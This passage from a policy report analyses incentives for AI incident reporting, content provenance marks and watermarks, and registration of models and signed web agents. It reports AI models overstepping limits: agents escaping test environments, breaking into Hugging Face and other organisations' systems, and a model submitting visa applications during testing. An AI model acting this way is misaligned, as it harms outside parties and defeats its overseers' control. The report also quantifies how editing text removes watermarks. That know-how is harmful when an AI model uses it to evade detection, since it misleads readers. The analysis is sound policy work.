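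Both papers are theoretical, so they show when companies could gain from sharing, but not how often they share. For AI, the incentive to report depends largely on who suffers from a rival's accident. If an accident at one developer brings new restrictions on all of them, a developer may gain more than 5 by helping a rival avoid it, in which case it will report without outside pressure. If customers instead leave the rival for the developer that kept quiet, that developer has even less incentive to warn anyone than in the example.

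### What a pilot gets for a confession

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the space agency NASA took over the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

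1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of what happened, with a detachable strip for the sender's name and contact details.
2. NASA's analysts read the account and look for urgent hazards. They may telephone the sender with questions. They pass on reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities, without the usual protection.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the sender as proof of filing.
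4. The analysts remove details that could identify anyone, add the account to a public database, and alert those who can fix the hazard.
5. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way and finds a violation, the sender produces the strip and the FAA waives the fine or suspension.

The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, the sender filed within ten days, and the FAA had not found them in violation during the previous five years. The FAA can still put the violation on record.

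A pilot who spends a few minutes reporting a mistake can gain protection from suspension. If the FAA has a 10% chance of discovering the mistake and a suspension would be a loss of 50 to the pilot, staying silent carries an expected loss of 5, compared with perhaps 1 for filing a report. The system receives around 100,000 reports a year.

Pilots need a penalty to be protected from, as well as confidentiality, if they are to report honestly. If the FAA never suspended anyone, a waiver would not protect pilots from anything. In this report's terms, the waiver is an access benefit and the FAA is the gatekeeper. The FAA loses little by granting it, because its own rules already bar it from using the reports to punish people, except for accidents or crimes.

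### A number for every flaw

Since 1999, software companies have been able to refer to each publicly known security flaw by a single number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which the US nonprofit MITRE runs with government money. Before then, two security tools might list the same flaw under different names, and a customer could not easily tell whether both had found it.

A researcher who finds a flaw usually contacts the software's maker or another organisation authorised to issue CVE numbers. That organisation reserves a number but withholds the details while the maker prepares a fix. It then publishes a short record with a description, the affected versions and a link to more information. Security tools, software updates and news reports use the same number. In December 2021, companies all over the world searched their systems for CVE-2021-44228, a flaw in a widely used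 logging program.

A researcher who reports a software flaw under a CVE number gets public credit, which helps to win work, and sometimes a cash reward. The software's maker gets time to fix the flaw and, if it issues its own CVE numbers, some control over how the record describes it. The developers of curl, a program for transferring data, started issuing their own numbers in 2024, partly because others had been publishing bogus reports of flaws in it. Users can match a warning to the software they run. Nobody gains by inventing a private number, so using the shared ones is self-enforcing in the strict sense. Funding the system is not self-enforcing, and in April 2025 the US government's contract with MITRE, which runs it, came within a day of running out.

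CVE also avoids most of the reporting problem, because anyone with a copy of a program can find a flaw and ask for a number, even if the maker stays silent. But when an AI model misbehaves during internal testing, its developer may be the only party that knows.

### Forms and deadlines for AI

After defining AI incidents, the OECD published *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), which lists 29 fields for a report, seven of them mandatory. Governments can adopt this format without requiring anyone to report incidents.

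The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that opened in 2020, does not depend on developers' cooperation. Members of the public submit news stories and other published accounts, and editors group those about the same event under one number, much as CVE does. By 2025 the database held more than 1,000 incidents. It is useful for harms that journalists can see, such as faked videos or a chatbot's bad advice, but it holds very little about what happens inside AI laboratories.

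The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice that accompanies it, which developers can sign to show that they comply, turns this into deadlines for a first report:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious security breach, including the theft of a model;
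- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. These duties have applied since August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaking them.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law*). The form is short. It covers the nature of the incident, its date and whether it involved the use of a frontier model, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by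 the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

The reporting threshold in California's AI safety law matters far more than the form. Most of the law's incident categories require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The state said this did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The break-in would probably count under the OECD's definition, which includes damage to property. Developers who all use the same form could still produce very different records if they follow different definitions of an incident.

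There is no public count yet of the reports developers have filed under SB 53. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's schedule (*Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*), and will be anonymised (*What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*). Reports to the European Commission are also confidential. The best figures so far come from the companies. OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations by 30 September 2026 (Duball, 2026, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Its models had got past those organisations' security controls or may have disrupted their online services.

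In November California's governor published recommendations to expand incident reporting, among other measures. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites dozens of recent cases in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also want California to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. They describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. A threshold that excludes the Hugging Face break-in limits that evidence.

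New York and Illinois have also passed laws that include incident reporting, which *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes. New York's deadline is 72 hours. A developer may therefore owe reports on one incident to three states and the European Commission, each with its own form and deadline. In this case, a common form benefits the developer sending the reports. If preparing each report takes 0.3 units of effort, one form accepted by all four authorities saves 0.9. SB 53 already lets California accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own. Developers that must report will want a common form and keep to it, but the saving is too small to persuade a developer to report voluntarily.

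### Alerts between companies, and the Paris Call

Developers also share information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what the sharing covers: vulnerabilities that could compromise safety or security, attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. According to the same document, it is unclear exactly how members use the arrangement.

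Warning five competitors through a private group like this is less likely to lead to a lawsuit than filing a report with the government. Members also deal with each other repeatedly, so a company that never shares incidents can expect to hear about fewer. But outsiders can't check whether members share their serious incidents or mostly routine ones, and companies outside the group get no warning.

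On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), describes rapid alert systems as essential and commits the signatories to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The more detailed passage is much weaker, because the signatories only recognise the value of aligning how they classify incidents, sharing timely information on serious ones, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The Call sets no deadline for an alert and doesn't specify who should receive it.

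The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, while Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reported six and ten and noted that the Call was open to new signatories. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call has no means of enforcement. That is a fair objection to the promise of alerts, but a shared classification needs no enforcement because signatories have little reason to depart from it once they have one.

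### What candour cost in 2026

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the US State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form during testing, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of them. The next day the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that all AI companies must disclose and fix such incidents. The task force specified no penalties for companies that do not comply (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

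The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, then sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents and safeguards. The agency also plans to compel executives to testify, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The investigation was already public in September, as *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported, so Anthropic's disclosure can't have caused it. Still, another developer could easily conclude that reporting an incident attracts investigators.

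SB 53 gives developers only limited confidentiality when they report incidents. The public cannot request the reports, but the state's attorney general may pass them to the federal government. The attorney general can also sue developers under the law, and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Developers are in much the same position as pilots in 1975, when the FAA collected their reports itself.

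The effect on reporting, however, could go either way. Suppose an investigation costs a developer 30. If reporting an incident raises the chance of an investigation from 20% to 40%, it adds an expected 6 to the original cost of 5, giving the developer even more reason to stay silent. But if regulators demand everyone's incident files anyway, the chance might be 90% with or without a report. Reporting then adds nothing to the expected cost of an investigation, and a developer that kept quiet has to explain why. Sweeping demands for documents may discourage staff from writing down what went wrong more than they discourage reports.

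### Three remedies

One proposal is to send alerts only to companies that report their own incidents. In the example with eleven firms, a firm that didn't report would avoid a cost of 5 but lose the ten alerts it now gets free, which are worth 10. It would be better off reporting as long as at least six other firms reported. With only five others, the benefit would just equal the cost, so the scheme has a tipping point and might never get started.

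It also lets a company report something trivial at a cost of 0.5 and hide the incident that would cost 5. By the formula in the first section, the company does better by reporting the serious incident only if the chance of being exposed and then excluded is above 45% (4.5 divided by 10). Requiring companies to report something would not help much, since a company with no reports may have had no incidents.

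The threat to withhold alerts from developers that don't report incidents is least believable in emergencies. Suppose the scheme's operator learns of a fault that could let models escape from their test environments, and one developer has never reported anything. Withholding the alert from that developer would endanger everyone else, so the operator will probably send it. Companies can anticipate this, so the rule seems better suited to routine information, such as weekly summaries of attack methods.

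Legal protection directly reduces what the sender loses by reporting. If liability accounts for 3 of the 5 and reputation for 2, complete immunity still leaves a loss of 2, and the sender gains nothing from its own report. Immunity alone therefore doesn't make reporting worthwhile. Pilots file reports because silence is risky. A comparable rule for AI would need a penalty for concealment. For example, a penalty of 20 with a 30% chance of discovery would make the expected loss from silence 6. SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation, a small sum for a frontier developer. The EU's fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, so they could matter much more if the Commission can find out about incidents that developers conceal.

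Immunity could also leave the victim of a break-in without compensation, and a developer that could escape all liability by filing a report would have less reason to prevent the next break-in. The aviation scheme limits this problem by excluding accidents, crimes and deliberate violations. An AI version could bar the report from being used as evidence but still let the victim sue using other evidence.

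Anonymous reporting through a third party protects the reputation of whoever reports. The third party could also keep a private record of contributors, so that it can send routine alerts only to them without publishing their names. But anonymity works better for pilots than for AI developers, because hundreds of thousands of people fly or maintain aircraft in the United States and only a handful of companies train frontier models. A description of an unusual model breaking out of an unusual test might identify its developer. Removing those details protects the developer but may also remove what others could learn from the incident. And a developer whose model has broken into somebody's systems has to tell the victim, as OpenAI did with its 100 notices, so it can't remain anonymous to everyone.

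NASA's reporters, unlike AI developers, are also individuals, so a pilot can file without the airline's permission. AI employees have some similar routes. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, Cal OES's page for the SB 53 reporting portal, invites confidential reports from the public as well as developers, and governments that signed the Paris Call promised secure channels for whistleblowers. But using other routes can be risky. Duball reports that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of the three had been OpenAI's contact with outside auditors reviewing the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures.

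## Who gains from marking AI-generated content?

Marking an image as AI-generated, like reporting an incident, admits something that could have been kept quiet. The admission is much smaller, though, and companies and users have made it billions of times. The same technology lets a photographer prove that a picture came from a camera. That proof can raise the picture's price, while marking an image as AI-generated probably won't, so the incentive to mark content depends heavily on who is marking it and what kind of content it is.

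### How a signed credential works

The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). According to NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency and its Australian, British and Canadian counterparts, the coalition formed in 2021 to unite a project led by Adobe with one led by Microsoft and the BBC. Its Content Credentials are signed data attached to a media file, recording where the file came from and how it was changed. For an AI-generated image, C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes roughly these steps:

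1. The image generator records that the file is new and that AI made it, along with the name of the tool and the time.
2. It signs the record with a secret key and embeds it in the file. The signature covers the image as well as the record, so a later change to either one is detectable.
3. If someone edits the image in a program that supports the standard, the program adds the edit to the record.
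4. Anyone can upload the file to a free checking site. "Valid" means that nobody has tampered with the file since the last signature, and "trusted" means that the signer is also on C2PA's list of approved signers. If the site finds no credentials, either the tool never attached any or something removed them.

Credentials are easy to lose by accident. A screenshot is a new file without them, and many websites remove them when a user uploads a picture. In *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, Mantzarlis (2025) found that saving an AI-generated video to a laptop before uploading it to a different platform was enough to remove its credentials.

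As with the signed AI risk manifest described earlier, the signature shows only that nobody has altered the record, not that the record is true. For example, if someone uses a signing camera to photograph a fake image on a computer screen, the photograph will still carry a valid signature.

### How a watermark differs

An invisible watermark is part of the content itself. Google's SynthID, for example, hides a signal in an image's pixels, where it can survive a screenshot. But a watermark holds very little information, and C2PA warns that people can sometimes remove or forge one. A third method, fingerprinting, doesn't change the file. A service calculates a number from the pixels, stores it with the credentials, and later looks for a match, though any match is only probable.

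A watermark in text has to be in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a language model often has several equally good options for the next word, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally picks one at random. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the pick. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can work out what the picks should have been and count how many match.

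Suppose a passage contains 40 choices between two equally good words. An unmarked passage will match the key on about 20 of them by chance, and a marked passage will match on all 40. A checker that accepts one false alarm in a hundred needs 28 matches to report a watermark. If somebody changes a quarter of the words at random, and each choice depends on the four words before it, a choice can be checked only when all five words are intact, which happens 24% of the time (0.75⁵). About 10 of the 40 choices survive and about half of the other 30 match by chance, for a total of about 25, so the checker will usually miss the watermark.

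Detection fell similarly in OpenAI's own tests. With a target false-alarm rate of 1%, its detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages, but only 17% after a quarter of the words had changed (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Computer code and factual passages are also hard to mark because they leave the model little choice of words.

Only someone with access to the key can check a text for a watermark. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company limits its text detector to regulators, journalists, researchers and similar groups, plus some businesses with legal duties of their own. This restriction makes it harder for a deceiver to keep editing a text until the mark disappears, but it also prevents most readers from checking for the mark.

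### Photographers and illustrators

A trusted signature can raise the price of a photograph, just as a trusted certificate can raise the price of a well-tested AI system. If a newspaper thinks a fifth of the pictures it is offered are worthless fakes, it will pay a fifth less for an unsigned picture than for a signed one. Part of that difference can go to the camera maker. A photographer can gain from signing even if no other photographer does, as long as the newspaper checks signatures. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* that Adobe, the BBC and several camera makers have adopted the standard.

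Signing can also protect a reputation. If a politician's office signs every picture it releases, a fake without the signature is harder to pass off as genuine, as the NSA guide points out.

An illustrator who admits to using AI has no comparable buyer. Experiments on labels disagree about how much the admission costs:

- Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, surveyed a representative sample of 3,861 people. An AI label on a news article about a proposed policy made readers think it less accurate and lowered their interest in the policy, but didn't change their support for it.
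- *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a policy. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human expert did, and some nothing. The message was about equally persuasive in every case.
- *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes an earlier comparison of ten label designs. All ten made people believe that the content was AI-made or edited, and none changed how much they engaged with it.

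More recent work is less reassuring for creators. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac et al., 2026) cites two studies (Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer, 2026; Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2026) as evidence that engagement can decline when a post carries an AI label, and adds that this could discourage disclosure. A small decline would matter to someone who earns a living from views, even if a survey of a few thousand people couldn't detect it. If the label has no effect on engagement, the creator still has no reason to volunteer one.

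Marks can also be unfair to people who used AI only for help. After Anthropic announced its watermark, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that proofreading alone might trigger it. Anthropic replied two days later that the watermark attaches only to words Claude chooses, so a light proofread would often leave too few of those words to detect it. But Claude chooses every word in a translation, so an essay that someone writes in Polish and has Claude translate will carry the same mark as an essay Claude wrote on request.

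### What AI companies did before they had to

In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had had a text watermark ready for about a year. One insider, quoted by OODA Loop, said releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". OpenAI said it was concerned about the effect on groups such as non-native English speakers, but it also had commercial reasons to hesitate. People it surveyed favoured such a tool by four to one, but nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had watermarks "and a rival didn't", according to Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024).

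The condition about the rival makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If only one company marks its text, it loses those users, and if both do, either can gain them by quietly stopping. A promise to go second therefore wouldn't have solved the problem.

AI companies were much more willing to mark images. OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to its images in 2024, and in May 2026 it also adopted SynthID, a competitor's watermark, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The two methods complement each other because credentials hold more detail and the watermark lasts longer. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July, by which time it had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, according to C2PA (2026). TikTok uses the labels to let people choose how much AI content they see, so other companies' marks are commercially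 useful to it.

Some of what OpenAI and TikTok did in the summer of 2026 was probably early compliance with the European Union's marking rules. The EU had adopted the rules in 2024, and both companies knew when the rules would start to apply. Their steps also appear to reflect shared interest, and no law specifically required OpenAI to choose Google's watermark or TikTok to sit on a committee.

Sharing a watermark also helped less than it sounds. The EBU, the European broadcasters' association, tested the companies' public detectors and explains that Google's recognizes only content from Google's tools and OpenAI's only content from OpenAI's, although both look for SynthID. Meta uses a different watermark. OpenAI did not have to invent a watermark, but a journalist with a picture of unknown origin still has to try one detector after another.

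Membership figures also exaggerate the commitment, since joining a coalition takes much less effort than changing products. C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates in early 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*. By May, 54 products from 31 companies had passed the coalition's test of whether they implement the standard correctly, and C2PA says another 120 companies had expressed interest. The test was less than a year old and had a queue, so the number of products that pass should grow.

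### What the law added

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, which build generative AI systems, to make their output recognisable to software as artificial. Deployers, which use those systems, must visibly disclose deepfakes. The duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers had until 2 December to meet the marking requirement for systems already on the market, as Conventus Law explains. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025).

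The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June, with one part for providers and another for deployers (summarised in WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). About 190 organisations signed it.

Companies then quickly began watermarking text. Anthropic writes that it is watermarking Claude's output "to comply with the EU AI Act". OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* gives the same reason. In the first section's terms, the EU is a gatekeeper and its market is the access benefit. The law also removes the problem in OpenAI's survey, at least within Europe, because users who dislike watermarks can't avoid them by switching to another law-abiding company.

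A good test of each company's own interest in marking text is how far it went beyond the legal minimum. OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT text only for EU users but lets business customers who build on its models opt in anywhere, according to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The French developer Mistral released its marking tools on 2 December, the day the grace period ended. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* says that marking is always on in its chat product but off by default for customers who build their own.

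Anthropic marks Claude's output worldwide, the widest coverage of the three, but says it doesn't yet have "a durable way to scope it by region" and will keep looking at other approaches. European law therefore affects users elsewhere because the product is difficult to split by region, and coverage might shrink if splitting it becomes easier.

Some companies have been slow to comply even with the law. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on the same day as the EU duties, requires AI providers with at least a million users to offer the public a detector for their own content. That month Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS looked for detectors from thirteen large providers and ran 243 tests. They found dedicated public detectors for only six, and only one of those correctly identified every image from its own company's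 generator.

### Platforms

A mark helps ordinary viewers only if the platform where they see the content reads the mark and shows a label. Indicator first tested whether platforms do this in October 2025, when it published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

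For its second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Whether a post got a label depended on the tool that made it, the device that uploaded it and the platform.

Part of the explanation is almost comically simple. IPTC, the body that sets technical standards for the news industry, has a standard vocabulary for stating how a picture was made, and all three generators use it. But Meta writes the statement in the ordinary description fields of the file, while OpenAI and Google put it inside Content Credentials, and those two use different versions of the C2PA standard. The platforms in turn look in different places:

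| Platform | Reads Meta's mark | Reads OpenAI's mark | Reads Google's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | sometimes | no | no |
| LinkedIn | no | yes | yes |
| Pinterest | yes | yes | no |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised two of the three generators, which is presumably why both scored 67%. IPTC proposes that every generator write the statement in both places. This would take very little effort, and no company has an obvious reason to prefer the current inconsistency.

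This looks like the radio problem from the first section, except that a station on the wrong channel loses its own listeners, while Google and Pinterest lose almost nothing when Pinterest fails to label a picture made with Google's tools. The missing label harms the viewer instead, so the companies that could fix the problem are in no hurry. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at Berkeley, told Indicator that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms".

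Labelling had improved by the autumn. On 21 September 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them to four platforms from empty accounts. A day later Instagram had labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. Together they had labelled 36 of 59 (61%). Indicator's audits used different tools, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% is too large for differences in method alone to explain. The new law and better detection may have contributed.

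In the same experiment, TikTok labelled neither of the files made with OpenAI's tools, although OpenAI attaches credentials that anyone can verify. TikTok had joined the steering committee of the body responsible for those credentials two months earlier. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, the platforms had removed most of the original marks, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checkers could still read. When a platform removes a mark, everyone who later copies the picture loses the benefit of the generator's marking. A phone company causes the same problem when it drops the signed caller identification on a call.

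They also examined 500 ordinary posts by hand. Among posts found by searching for subjects such as war, floods and elections, they identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which had a platform label. European law puts less pressure on platforms than on the providers and deployers of AI systems, who bear the AI Act's marking duties. The Digital Services Act lists labels as one of several measures that large platforms can take against serious risks, but doesn't strictly require them.

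### Would unmarked content come to look suspect?

People who want to deceive won't mark their fakes, and the law can't do much about some of these people. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, points to foreign governments, which are outside the EU's jurisdiction, and to people who run modified open-weight models on their own computers. The disclosure duty for deepfakes also exempts individuals acting in a purely personal capacity.

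Supporters of marking can reply that it doesn't require deceivers to cooperate. If honest people sign their pictures, viewers will grow suspicious of unsigned ones, which will push the remaining honest people to sign, so marking would enforce itself. C2PA already advises treating files without valid credentials "cautiously". The NSA guide predicts that if credentials spread widely, the public will become suspicious of media without them, but it says that a missing credential "should not automatically make media less trustworthy".

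The argument works for photographs, up to a point. Suppose that of 100 pictures, 80 are real photographs and 20 are AI-generated fakes. If nobody signs, an unsigned picture has a 20% chance of being fake. If half the photographers sign, 60 unsigned pictures remain, 20 of them fake, and the chance rises to 33%. If 90% sign, it rises to 71%. Each photographer who signs makes the remaining unsigned pictures more suspect, so the incentive to sign grows as more photographers do it.

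But this assumes that platforms preserve signatures. If they strip half of them, then even when every photographer signs, viewers see 40 real photographs without signatures, along with the 20 fakes. At most 33% of unsigned pictures would be fake, so viewers who treated them all as fakes would be wrong at least two times out of three. The platforms' indifference therefore also weakens photographers' incentive to sign.

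Labels on AI content, by contrast, help deceivers who avoid them. Suppose nobody signs photographs and 20 of 100 pictures are fake. If AI companies label half of the fakes, 10 of the 90 unlabelled pictures are fake, so the chance that an unlabelled picture is fake falls from 20% to 11%. A deceiver who avoids the label is then more likely to be believed than before labels existed. Labelling more of the fakes increases this advantage, because a larger share of the unlabelled pictures is real.

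Experiments suggest that viewers do reason somewhat like this. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI-generated images. But people also became more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI-generated images, and more receptive to false claims illustrated with real photographs. A propagandist can exploit the latter effect without AI, by putting a false caption on an old photograph.

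The argument about unmarked content gives photographers some reason to sign their pictures, but it gives AI users very little reason to label theirs. As long as most unlabelled pictures are photographs, people will usually take an unlabelled AI picture for a photograph.

### The anonymous witness

WITNESS objects to the spread of signed credentials for a different reason, which is that they can identify people who want to stay anonymous. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) quotes a scenario from the group's report. A documentary filmmaker uses editing software with Content Credentials because her distributors require it. By default, the software attaches her account details, including the name she entered when she installed it, to every file she exports. She films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise and sends the clip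 to a press freedom group, intending to stay anonymous, but the file contains her name.

The report also describes slower ways to lose anonymity. Places, times and device numbers that are harmless in a single file could reveal an activist's movements when combined over months of published work. A government could require journalists to register their identity before their pictures can carry credentials, and this would need no change to the C2PA standard.

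One reply is that a mark doesn't need to identify anybody. Anthropic says its text watermark and file credentials contain no information about the user, and a label needs none if its only purpose is to show that AI was involved. WITNESS generally supports transparency rules and worked on the EU's code, so it objects to how companies and governments might implement the rules. Software that left names out unless the user deliberately added them would have protected the filmmaker.

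That reply works less well for photographs, where a signature is valuable largely because it identifies who is vouching for the picture. A news agency can sign on behalf of its photographers without naming them. Someone who films a police shooting on a phone and posts it directly has no agency to sign for them, and if viewers have learned to distrust unsigned video, that person must choose between being believed and staying anonymous. Stronger pressure to sign makes this choice harder.

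## What can a register offer AI developers in return for signing up?

A developer that registers an AI system usually has to tell an authority who it is and what the system does, often before the system is on sale. This takes time and may reveal the developer's plans, so the developer will want something in return. Registers in other fields offer two rewards. The first is priority, which gives whoever registers first a better claim than anyone who registers later. The second is market access, which is a reward wherever someone excludes those who haven't registered.

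### First come, first served

Registering first matters only if entries compete for something scarce. Two satellites that use the same frequency from neighbouring positions interfere with each other, so operators want their governments to file first with the International Telecommunication Union, which keeps the radio register. Each domain name can have only one holder, so a company that delays may find that someone else already has its name.

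People therefore register early without prompting, and sometimes too early. Governments have filed for satellites that nobody built, so the ITU cancels a claim if the operator doesn't start using the frequency within seven years.

A training run, the long computation that produces a model, gives a developer no such claim to protect. Two developers can train almost identical models in the same week without interfering with each other. Chips and electricity are scarce, but developers buy them, and registering a run wouldn't provide either. By the first section's test, a developer that registers a run gets no compatibility or access benefit. If the register is public, registering also shows rivals what the developer is planning.

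A government could create priority by law, as it does with patents. For example, the first developer to register a new kind of model could win the exclusive right to sell it for a year. Developers would register, but they would also race to be first. The government would also have to stop everyone else from selling similar models, which would take more policing than a simple duty to register.

### Numbers for models

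Test records, incident reports and content marks are more useful if they identify the model in the same way. Once a model is public, using a shared number for it would be self-enforcing, as it is with CVE numbers for software flaws. But numbers never run out, so registering early brings no reward, and a developer with an unreleased model gains nothing by letting outsiders refer to it.

*International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new international bodies, describes a plan by Mulgan and others (2023) for a Global AI Observatory. Its work would include keeping a registry of "crucial AI systems", running a standard database of incidents and publishing an annual report. Governments would learn a lot from the observatory, but it is hard to see what a developer would get from it.

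Model numbers also have a technical weakness. The most exact way to identify a model is a digital fingerprint calculated from its weights, the numbers that training produces. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint but has almost no effect on the model's behaviour, so anyone with a copy can make a registered model appear unregistered. A register would need a rule for when a modified copy counts as a new model, and someone to apply it.

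### Signed agents

AI agents, which browse websites and make purchases on a user's behalf, have a more immediate reason to identify themselves. Many websites block automated visitors. Well-behaved bots used to write their names in a text field attached to each request, but any other bot could write the same name. A newer method, Web Bot Auth, uses signatures. It works roughly as the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, describes:

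1. The agent's operator creates a secret key and a matching public key, and publishes the public one at a known address on its own website.
2. The agent signs each request with the secret key. The signature covers the site or page it wants to visit, the time, an expiry time and a label for the key.
3. The website, or a company that filters traffic for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

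The key is on the operator's own website, so the domain name system already establishes who owns the name. The reward for signing is access to websites. Cloudflare, one of the largest companies that filter web traffic, announced a directory of signed agents in August 2025. Lee's *The age of agents* lists the first four as ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Operators apply to join and must follow Cloudflare's policy, and website owners decide which visitors to admit. Customers of its competitor Akamai can also choose to allow, challenge, delay or block a verified bot, according to Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic*.

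Companies adopted the method before there was an agreed standard. According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, OpenAI signs its agents' requests and an Amazon agent service signs by default, but the IETF's working group adopted its first draft only in September 2026.

Websites don't generally refuse an agent just because it is unsigned. specification.website's *Web Bot Auth* advises them to treat unsigned requests as they did before, and TinyFish points out that a missing signature doesn't show that a visitor is malicious, or even that it is a bot. Crawlbase's *Web Bot Auth* (2026) says that access is splitting into separate tracks for signed and unsigned agents. As evidence, it notes that Cloudflare introduced signatures on the same day in July 2025 that it began blocking AI crawlers by default. But that blocking applies to crawlers, which collect text for AI companies, and a shop has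 much more reason to admit an agent sent to buy something.

Payment networks could be stricter about which agents they accept. Visa and Mastercard both launched schemes in 2025 that help merchants recognise approved shopping agents. However, the networks can't easily refuse every agent outside their schemes, because an agent that types its owner's card number into an ordinary checkout page looks much like the owner.

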